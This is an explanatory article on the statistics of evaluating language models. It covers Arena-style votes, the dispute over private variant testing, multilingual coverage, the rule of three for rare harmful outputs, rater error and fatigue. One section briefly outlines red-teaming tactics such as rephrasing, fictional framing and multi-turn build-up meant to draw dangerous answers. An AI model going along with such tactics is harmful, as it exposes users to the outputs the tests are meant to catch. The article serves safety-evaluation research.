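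New models get votes faster if LMArena shows them more often. An earlier version of its *Leaderboard Policy* gave a model five times the normal weight in the random draw until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the normal weight. The current policy describes the draw as typically uniform, with adjustments. LMArena reweights the votes when it calculates scores, so that the models it shows most often don't distort the result.

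Arena also corrects for two biases in a newer source of votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which now estimates the size of both biases along with the models' strengths.

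Letting users choose the prompts has one statistical advantage. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which describes a set of 128,287 Arena votes, notes that voters almost never compare different pairs of models on the same prompt. Nearly every vote therefore brings a new prompt, and usually a different person, which is the most efficient design in the table above. But when only one person judges each prompt, researchers can't measure agreement or check whether a model won because it was better or because it happened to get prompts that suited it.

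The bigger loss is control over what the average covers. Software and IT accounted for 3,086,586 of Arena's votes on 22 November, a third of the total. Suppose a model wins 55% of its coding comparisons and 48% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 49.4% if coding makes up a fifth of the votes, and 50.3% if coding makes up a third. The model would go from losing more often than it wins to winning more often than it loses, without any change in its abilities. The mix of votes does shift in practice, because votes from converted chats involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, according to the changelog.

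### The dispute over private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. A developer could test several variants, release the one with the best score, and leave the other scores unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and concluded that this practice distorted the ranking. It identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main site in early 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

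Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. With 3,000 votes, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of around 11 points for the same numbers of variants and votes. The error shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

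Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena rightly objects that the researchers chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. If the variants really differ in strength, much of the gain from choosing the best one is real, because voters prefer it.

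The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model on the live site under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes only the higher score can still place above those four models by chance.

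The critique also concerns unequal access. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If the mix of prompts changes after a model leaves, its old votes are no longer comparable with new ones.

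More votes also give a developer more data to train on. When researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that this test has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts, but not how much its Arena score would rise.

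Many of the critics work at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they disclose this. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought Arena's first replies did not address the main point, that companies could quietly drop their bad scores. Arena's current policy deals with part of the problem. Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, keeps a public list of retired models, and removes a model from the ranking if the released version differs from the tested one. Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. New votes should remove most of the luck from published scores, but large developers can still get more feedback than small ones.

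### Choosing comparisons and stopping early

Evaluators need fewer judgements if they use the results so far to choose which models to compare next. A vote is most informative when its outcome is least predictable. The information it gives about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. This equals 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so a vote on the lopsided pair gives about a third as much information. An efficient procedure therefore places a new model roughly with a few comparisons across the whole range, then compares it mainly with models ranked close to it.

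Pairing models of similar strength would help little at the top of Arena's ranking. The first model has only about a 0.55 probability of beating the fifteenth, so a vote on any pair among the top fifteen provides within about 1% of the maximum information. Evaluators can still direct votes to the models whose scores are most uncertain. Singh and colleagues urge Arena to adopt such a method, which its organisers had proposed earlier.

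A stopping rule also saves judgements by ending the study once the answer is clear. But an evaluator can't just repeat an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop at the first significant result, because ten such checks raise the chance of declaring a winner between equal models from 5% to about 19%.

The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, avoids this error. To test whether a new model wins 55% of comparisons or only 50%, the evaluator starts with a score of 1. Each win multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the score reaches 32, the evaluator concludes that the new model is better. If it falls to about 0.2, the evaluator stops looking for a five-point edge. These limits give the same error rates as the fixed design with 784 comparisons. On average, the test needs about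 490 comparisons if the edge is real and about 290 if the models are equal, which is 37% and 63% fewer than the fixed design.

These are averages, and an unlucky study can need more than 784 judgements. The saving also depends on judgements arriving one at a time or in small batches. A team that sends all its pairs to a hundred raters at once saves nothing, because it has to pay for the full sample.

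Evaluators can also choose which prompts to repeat. A model may pass a prompt on one attempt and fail on the next, so Kher and colleagues keep a running estimate of its pass rate on each prompt and track how uncertain that estimate is. They aimed to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a chosen threshold. Their method calculates how much one more attempt at each prompt should reduce the uncertainty in that number, and runs the most useful attempt next. It took 43% to 44% fewer attempts than repeating every prompt equally on two tests of AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a set of pairwise comparisons.

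The method saved almost nothing on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model refused nearly every prompt almost every time, and the threshold was a refusal rate of 95%, so it took many attempts to confirm that each prompt was above it. With a threshold of 80% or lower, a few attempts were enough for most prompts, and the method saved 54% to 84%. Kher and colleagues counted model runs, but the saving would carry over to human work if a person had to judge each output.

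Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, tried to find the best of several models for a stream of prompts. Their method is more likely to request a human-written reference answer for a prompt when the models' answers differ widely and the best model is still in doubt. Across ten datasets, it found the best model with up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than the best competing method.

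The saving varied greatly between datasets, and on some it was smaller when the chosen model only had to be close to the best. When the model had to be within 2.5% of the best score, the method saved nothing on three datasets and needed 20% and 28% more reference answers on two others. On a grammar-correction task, it saved less than 1% even when the margin was 0.1%. A program scored the answers by their similarity to the reference, which works poorly for open-ended writing. The 71.67% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many human preference votes a similar method would save.

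Even with these methods, separating very close models takes many comparisons. For a one-point edge, Wald's test would need about 12,000 on average, or some 400 hours of rating at two minutes each. An evaluator who can treat models that close as tied would save far more time by testing for a five-point edge instead.

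## Use cases, languages and rare failures left untested

A model can do well on average and still handle tax questions in Bengali badly. To check for this, a developer needs a separate estimate for each combination of use and language, so the number of judgements multiplies:

judgements = uses × languages × judgements per combination

Testing 20 use cases in 10 languages, with 400 judgements per combination, would require 80,000 judgements. At two minutes each, they would take about 2,700 hours. At an hour each, as in *GDPval*, they would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Splitting the users into five groups, for example by age, would raise the total to 400,000 judgements.

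Even 400 judgements per combination are enough to reliably detect only an edge of seven points or more between two models. If the models are equally good, a developer who tests all 200 combinations at the usual 5% level should expect about ten false positives. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% requires a much stricter threshold, and detecting the same edge then takes about 2.6 times as many judgements.

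An average over the combinations is far cheaper, but it can hide a bad combination. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 95% of the time in 199 combinations and 50% of the time in the other one. Its average is 94.8%, barely below the 95% it would have without the bad combination. With only 800 judgements, four per combination, the developer would struggle to find the problem. The bad combination has a 69% chance of showing at least two failures out of four, but about three of the good ones would also be expected to do so by chance.

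The developer could save judgements by assuming that the effects of use and language can be added together, which would leave 29 quantities to estimate instead of 200. The assumption fails when a model is good at a task and good at a language but bad at the two together. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test where something like this happened. A model gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English, but five to eight in each of five other languages, mostly on a subset of 25 prompts. The individual percentages are very uncertain because there were so few prompts, and a program labelled the responses. The highest rate, 24% for Yoruba on that subset, rests on six responses that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

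### Neglected uses and languages

In medicine, the uses tested can be far from the real ones. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients, and the rest used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Of the studies with real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials. An earlier review of 519 healthcare evaluations, by Bedi and colleagues, put the share using real patient data at 5%. The two reviews may define such data differently, so the increase is not necessarily progress.

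Exam questions are presumably popular because they come with an answer key and need no raters. But Chen and colleagues report that models' performance relative to humans depended strongly on how realistic the task was, so exam results are a poor guide to clinical work. At least a quarter of the studies also had a sample size below 30, too small to split by language or type of patient.

Large studies can have narrow coverage too. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in 10 Indian languages. The raters worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. A judgement took about five minutes and paid 10 rupees, which implies about 7,600 hours of work and 910,000 rupees (roughly $11,000) in pay.

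Yet the study had only 20 prompts per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Most of the judgements went into comparing every pair of models. The 20 models tested in Hindi form 190 pairs. With 20 prompts, and 10% of the comparisons repeated to check consistency, that makes 4,180 comparisons, each with three raters. Using 200 prompts would have taken about 125,000 judgements for Hindi alone.

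Watts and colleagues say hundreds of prompts would be impractical with this design, so they plan to make fewer comparisons per prompt. That seems right, since a Bradley–Terry ranking doesn't require comparing every pair, and five questions aren't enough to establish whether a model's health advice in Odia is sound. They also used no human raters for their safety test because they thought it unethical to show workers toxic text. Instead, they had GPT-4 judge the Hindi outputs and checked them against a list of banned words, which missed many toxic outputs because it contained mostly word stems.

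Most languages have much less coverage than these ten. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, gathers counts from several regions:

| Region | Languages | Covered by benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 2,144 | fewer than 80 |
| Southeast Asia | about 1,300 | 36 |
| South Asia | about 800 | 29 |
| The Americas (indigenous languages) | over 1,000 | fewer than 25 |

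The figures for Southeast and South Asia each come from a single large benchmark, so other projects may add a few languages. The counts also exaggerate the share of people affected, because most people speak one of a few large languages. But computers can score many benchmarks without raters, so human evaluation probably reaches fewer languages than the table suggests.

Marivate, who works on African languages, argues that more money for short-term annotation projects would not solve the problem. Judging whether an answer is accurate and culturally appropriate requires expertise beyond the ability to read the language, and few people have it. Many past projects also took data and labour from communities and gave them little pay, credit or control in return, which makes new raters harder to recruit.

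Volunteer projects can help. In one, Aya, collaborators from over 100 countries wrote training data in 65 languages. But volunteers tire and drop out, and such projects may attract emigrants and people with good internet access more than the communities most affected. Researchers can also use statistical methods to pick the test items that best separate good models from bad ones, but these methods need an initial set of judgements, which the least-studied languages don't have.

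### What zero failures can rule out

A developer may also want to know how often a model does something seriously harmful, such as recommending a fatal dose. Even if raters find no such failures, the rate may not be zero. Suppose the model fails in a share p of its replies. The chance that n independent replies contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

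(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting any series of more than 30 operations without complications.

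Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models and gives the exact numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Judgements needed, all clean | Rater hours at two minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 |

A model that writes a million replies a day and fails once in 10,000 replies produces 100 failures a day. Ruling out that failure rate takes about 30,000 judgements in a row without a failure, while ordinary comparisons between models need a few hundred to several thousand judgements. The largest of the eight safety test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700.

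Kaur still sees some value in such tests. Seven of the eight sets are large enough that finding no failures is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher. Developers go wrong when they cite the same result as evidence about much rarer failures.

A model's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, the model has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 replies without a failure. For an 80% chance, it can fail at most about once in 134,000 replies. If raters do find one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 47,000 judgements in total to support the original claim.

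These calculations assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. Finding no failures would then rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,900. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

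The failure rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. For its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and listed four harmful cases. In one of the four cases, the model failed in about half of its responses. As Kaur points out, readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a failure, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

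### False alarms and missed failures

So far, the raters have made no mistakes. Suppose instead that a rater catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, and that the model fails once in 10,000 replies. In a million replies, the rater's verdicts would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
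| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 100, a hundred times the true rate.

Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all flags false. They describe a standard correction for the estimated rate:

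true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example above, this gives the correct answer of 1 in 10,000, but only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the developer believes the rate is 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate more than doubles, and if they believe it is 1.01%, the estimate becomes negative.

A more reliable remedy is to have a second rater check every flag. If the second rater is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, 81 real failures and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the confirmed flags are right. After a third rater checks those, almost 99% are right. The extra checks add only about 1% to the work, but the full process misses 27 of the 100 real failures. In practice, raters would often make the same mistakes, because an output that misleads one may mislead the next.

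Missed failures are harder to fix, since finding them means reading everything again. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells on average. A majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies the more common answer even when it is wrong.

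In a second experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling platform judged images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. After judging some of the images, they were shown the correct answer. People missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms when half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced misses. With 20% positive feedback images, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cases, while combining nine probabilities, corrected for people's tendency to guess too low, missed about 9%.

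It isn't clear how well these figures apply to reading text, or to failures a thousand times rarer. But if raters missed half of a model's failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 60,000 judgements with no failure reported, instead of 30,000. Developers can estimate the miss rate by planting known failures among the outputs.

### Finding a failure on purpose

In red-teaming, people try to cause failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. A red-teamer might rephrase a dangerous request, present it as fiction, or build up to it over several messages, using each reply to plan the next attempt. In an afternoon, an expert may find a failure that a random sample of 30,000 replies would miss. The developer can then fix it without knowing how common it is.

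But finding a failure does not show how often it happens, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out. The overall rate depends on what people ask as well as on how the model replies:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of prompt of (share of use × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a red-teamer finds a kind of prompt that produces a dangerous answer half the time. If one prompt in a thousand is of that kind, it causes a failure in one of every 2,000 replies. If one in a million is, the rate is one in two million. The red-teamer's discovery is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

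An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply to the individual attempts, because the red-teamer chooses each one in light of the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign of a hundred attempts as a single trial. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often it would succeed against unsafe models than safe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To shift the odds between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

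These success rates are illustrative, and developers seldom know the real ones. To estimate the real rates, developers would have to run the same campaign against models they already know to be safe or unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories often build suitable unsafe models but almost never publish the results of such a check.

Prompts written for safety tests are also a poor sample of ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may still closely resemble what attackers type, but researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

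### Letting a filter choose what people read

An automated filter can direct raters to the outputs most likely to be failures. But if raters read only those outputs, the developer learns nothing about failures the filter misses. The developer can solve this by sampling the suspicious outputs heavily and the rest lightly, then weighting each judgement to correct for the difference in sampling rates.

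Suppose a filter marks 10,000 of a million replies as suspicious, and raters read 2,000 of the marked replies and 2,000 of the rest. They find 16 failures in the marked sample, which is a fifth of that group, so they estimate 80 failures in the whole group. They find none in the sample from the other 990,000 replies. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or almost 1,500 more failures. The filter reduces the reading needed to study the failures it catches, but the developer still knows little about the total. To show that the filter missed no more than 80 failures, raters would need to read about 37,000 unmarked replies and find no failures.

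Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version of this design at Pinterest. Each post's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and a model's estimate of its risk, and is never zero. If the risk model gets worse, the estimates become less precise but not biased. A language model now labels the sampled posts, which has cut costs by more than 90%, and human experts check its decisions. The sampling method also works with human raters, so it does not depend on how far developers can trust automated judgements.

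### Asking the same question thousands of times

Some prompts cause a failure only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three attempts. This is weak evidence of safety, because three clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% on that prompt.

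In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models with 313 harmful requests and collected 10,000 replies to each. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave only its single most likely reply, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 replies, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automated judge scored the replies, and some of the failures may be its mistakes, since even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags in 10,000 attempts. Human raters could hardly have done this work, because scoring 3.13 million replies per model at two minutes each would take about 104,000 hours.

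The researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of replies they needed. They altered the model's internal activity to create a version that fails more often, then gave each failure a smaller weight. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies and the altered one fails once in 10. If each failure is about 1,000 times likelier under the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 replies, the altered model fails about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, weights vary between replies, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable.

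Angell and colleagues matched their earlier estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. A person could judge 500 replies to one prompt in about 17 hours, but the main experiment used 1,000 replies for each of the 313 requests, which would still take over 10,000 hours to judge. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Small changes in a request's wording can change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one.

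Much lower rates can be estimated in some settings. Yang and colleagues trained altered versions of two small models to estimate probabilities down to one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller model, it needed only 128 replies per estimate after training, although estimates for the rarest events could be wrong by a factor of about 16. In those tests, a program could determine with certainty whether the event had happened, whereas deciding whether medical advice is dangerous is much harder.

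Other methods avoid training a second model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to identify unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure, and spends more of the sampling budget on continuing them. Searching for prompts that trigger a rare failure is a riskier way to estimate its rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest outputs such a search often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero.

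### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

These methods estimate the risk for prompts the developer already has. After release, users will type many more, and some will be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how much riskier those prompts would be.

Their method first estimates the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if the model has never shown it. It converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten prompts with the highest scores. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten prompts and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

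Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst in 10,000 will fail once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in 10. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a test of 1,000 prompts that produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

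Most of these tests needed no raters because the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single computation. The same instructions can be worded in many other ways, so they also ran a smaller test with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, using a keyword search to detect useful instructions. Human raters would need over 33,000 hours to read that many replies. Forecasting reduces the number of prompts a developer has to test, but it still depends on a quick way to recognise failures.

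The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over longer ranges but did not test this, because checking the forecasts would have been too expensive. Since the line is fitted to only ten prompts, an unusual test set can also skew it.

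### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can see what people ask it. Jones and colleagues suggest continually updating the forecast with the riskiest prompts seen so far, which would show whether a serious failure is becoming more likely. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of rule-breaking content every day and alert a staff member when it changes by more than a set amount over a week. They found only a weak correlation between this share and the number of confirmed user reports. Many people don't report what they see, so counting reports is a poor substitute for sampling.

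Monitoring does not make random sampling by people more efficient. If a model writes a million replies a day and fails once in 10,000, raters who read 1,000 random replies a day will find a failure about once every ten days, and the reading takes 33 hours of work a day. They need filters or user reports to find failures sooner, and even then the failures have already reached users. That may be acceptable for a rude reply but not for one that recommends a fatal dose. Raters also have to restart their count when the developer replaces the model. At 1,000 replies a day, they need 30 days without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

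## How fatigue and repetition change ratings

The calculations so far assume that a rater's thousandth judgement is as good as the first. When it isn't, people tend to blame fatigue, but the word covers at least four things:

| What happens | Usual time scale | Typical signs in the data | Other possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiredness | Hours, within one session | Faster judgements, less spread in scores | Practice |
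| Boredom | Weeks of the same work | Longer runs of one label, falling agreement | A new mix of items, other commitments |
| Satisficing (doing just enough to get paid) | Any time | Generic answers that still pass the checks | Items that really are alike |
| Rater drift (a change in how a rater applies the same standard) | Hours to months | New scores for repeated items, mostly in one direction | A better grasp of the guidelines |

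The same rater can show several of these effects at once, but each needs a different remedy. A break may relieve tiredness, but it won't correct a rating standard that has shifted over a month.

### Scores that rise by the hour

Much of what researchers know about tired raters comes from studies of search engines. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand scores that raters gave web pages for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The raters chose one of five grades, from bad to perfect, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' working conditions were good by the standards of the field. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, auditors checked their work, and their hourly wage gave them little reason to rush.

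Scores still rose by 1.09 points for every hour of a session. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each judgement took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Thomas and colleagues think a tired rater finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. They add that their interface may have made high grades easier to click.

Getting faster would not, by itself, have shown that the raters were tired. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports almost the same speedup among translation raters, who became 0.17 to 0.20 seconds faster with each passage, and attributes it to learning. Tiredness explains the Bing results better because the scores also rose and converged.

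A change of one point an hour is too small to matter in most research papers. On a scale from 1 to 5 it amounts to 0.04 points, while the most common design in the review by Card and colleagues could detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. The change matters at Bing because two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most.

The time and date of a rating had larger effects. Scores were almost two points above average at 2 pm and far below average between 2 and 6 am, even after the researchers accounted for differences between raters. The day of the week could shift scores by up to two points. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which normally moves by about 0.1 points a day, fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. It recovered when Bing collected new judgements. The drop coincided with a religious festival, and the countries with the largest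 drops were mostly ones where many people observe it. The raters may have been tired or hungry, but the researchers could not confirm this.

### Steady work over months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found little of the fatigue they had expected. They examined about nine million pieces of work from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked those written by others. The most active 1% of workers describing images spent an estimated 45 eight-hour days on the task.

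Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. Those who checked answers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

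*A Glimpse Far into the Future* reports that a small minority of workers did satisfice. They began by describing details specific to each image and ended up writing stock sentences that fit almost any picture. Their descriptions still counted as correct, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed the change.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, randomly varying the accuracy required for acceptance of their work. A stricter threshold didn't make workers more careful. Those already above it carried on as before, and those below it tended to leave.

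These results are compatible with Bing's, because a rater can become a point more generous without giving an answer that the majority would call wrong. Comparing the beginning and end of several months would also miss tiredness that builds up during each session and disappears overnight. Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they liked, and those who got bored presumably did. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images reached 100 tasks, and the accuracy figures cover only them. The study is therefore good evidence that people who choose to continue with simple work remain accurate, but it provides little evidence about employees who have to finish a shift or about work that requires fine judgement of quality.

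### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Agreement fell sharply in a project where the raters had less freedom to leave. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the same 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets between March and May. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, so the raw agreement between two students fell from about 94% to 68%.

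The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mainly for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. That may be right, but the run lengths are weak evidence for it. If tweets arrive in random order and a rater uses each label with a fixed probability p, the expected length is:

average run = 1 / (1 − sum of p² over all labels)

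In the finished dataset, about 42% of tweets were negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, so a perfectly attentive rater would give the same label to an average of 1.6 tweets in a row. A rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.9. The longer runs could therefore mean that the students had drifted towards using "neutral" more often, or that the later tweets were different.

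The students' speed did not predict their agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students spent as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students judged a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. But the gaps also grew during the project, from under a day on average in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, when the students also had end-of-semester work. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of weeks of repetition. The 0.98 is also suspiciously high. The students were probably working side by side when they labelled those tweets,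 and they may have talked, although the software hid their labels from each other.

### The effect of what came before

A judgement can also depend on the items or questions before it. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Each worker judged up to 50 tweets. In two versions, workers answered one question for every tweet and then went through the same tweets again to answer the other.

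| Version | Judged hateful | Judged offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| All hate-speech questions first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All offensive-language questions first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People used each label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible reason the second round of judgements may have been worse. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports related experiments in which people became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more judgements within a task. The effect was statistically significant but small.

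Earlier items can push a rater's next score towards their own scores or away from them. A rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective. At Bing, the first grade of a session seemed to pull later grades towards it. Sessions that began with "perfect" contained 47% more "perfect" grades afterwards than usual, although some of those raters may have been generous throughout. Because the direction varies, evaluators can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment. Giving each rater a separate random order at least prevents the same earlier items from influencing every rater's score for an item.

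### Little evidence from long answers

None of these studies used long answers from language models, and there is little evidence from studies that did. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models, each 400 to 600 words long. They had a week to finish, and they worked at a stable pace, taking 5.2 minutes on a typical pair. Four reported no fatigue, two said fatigue might have changed their answers, and one said it would have.

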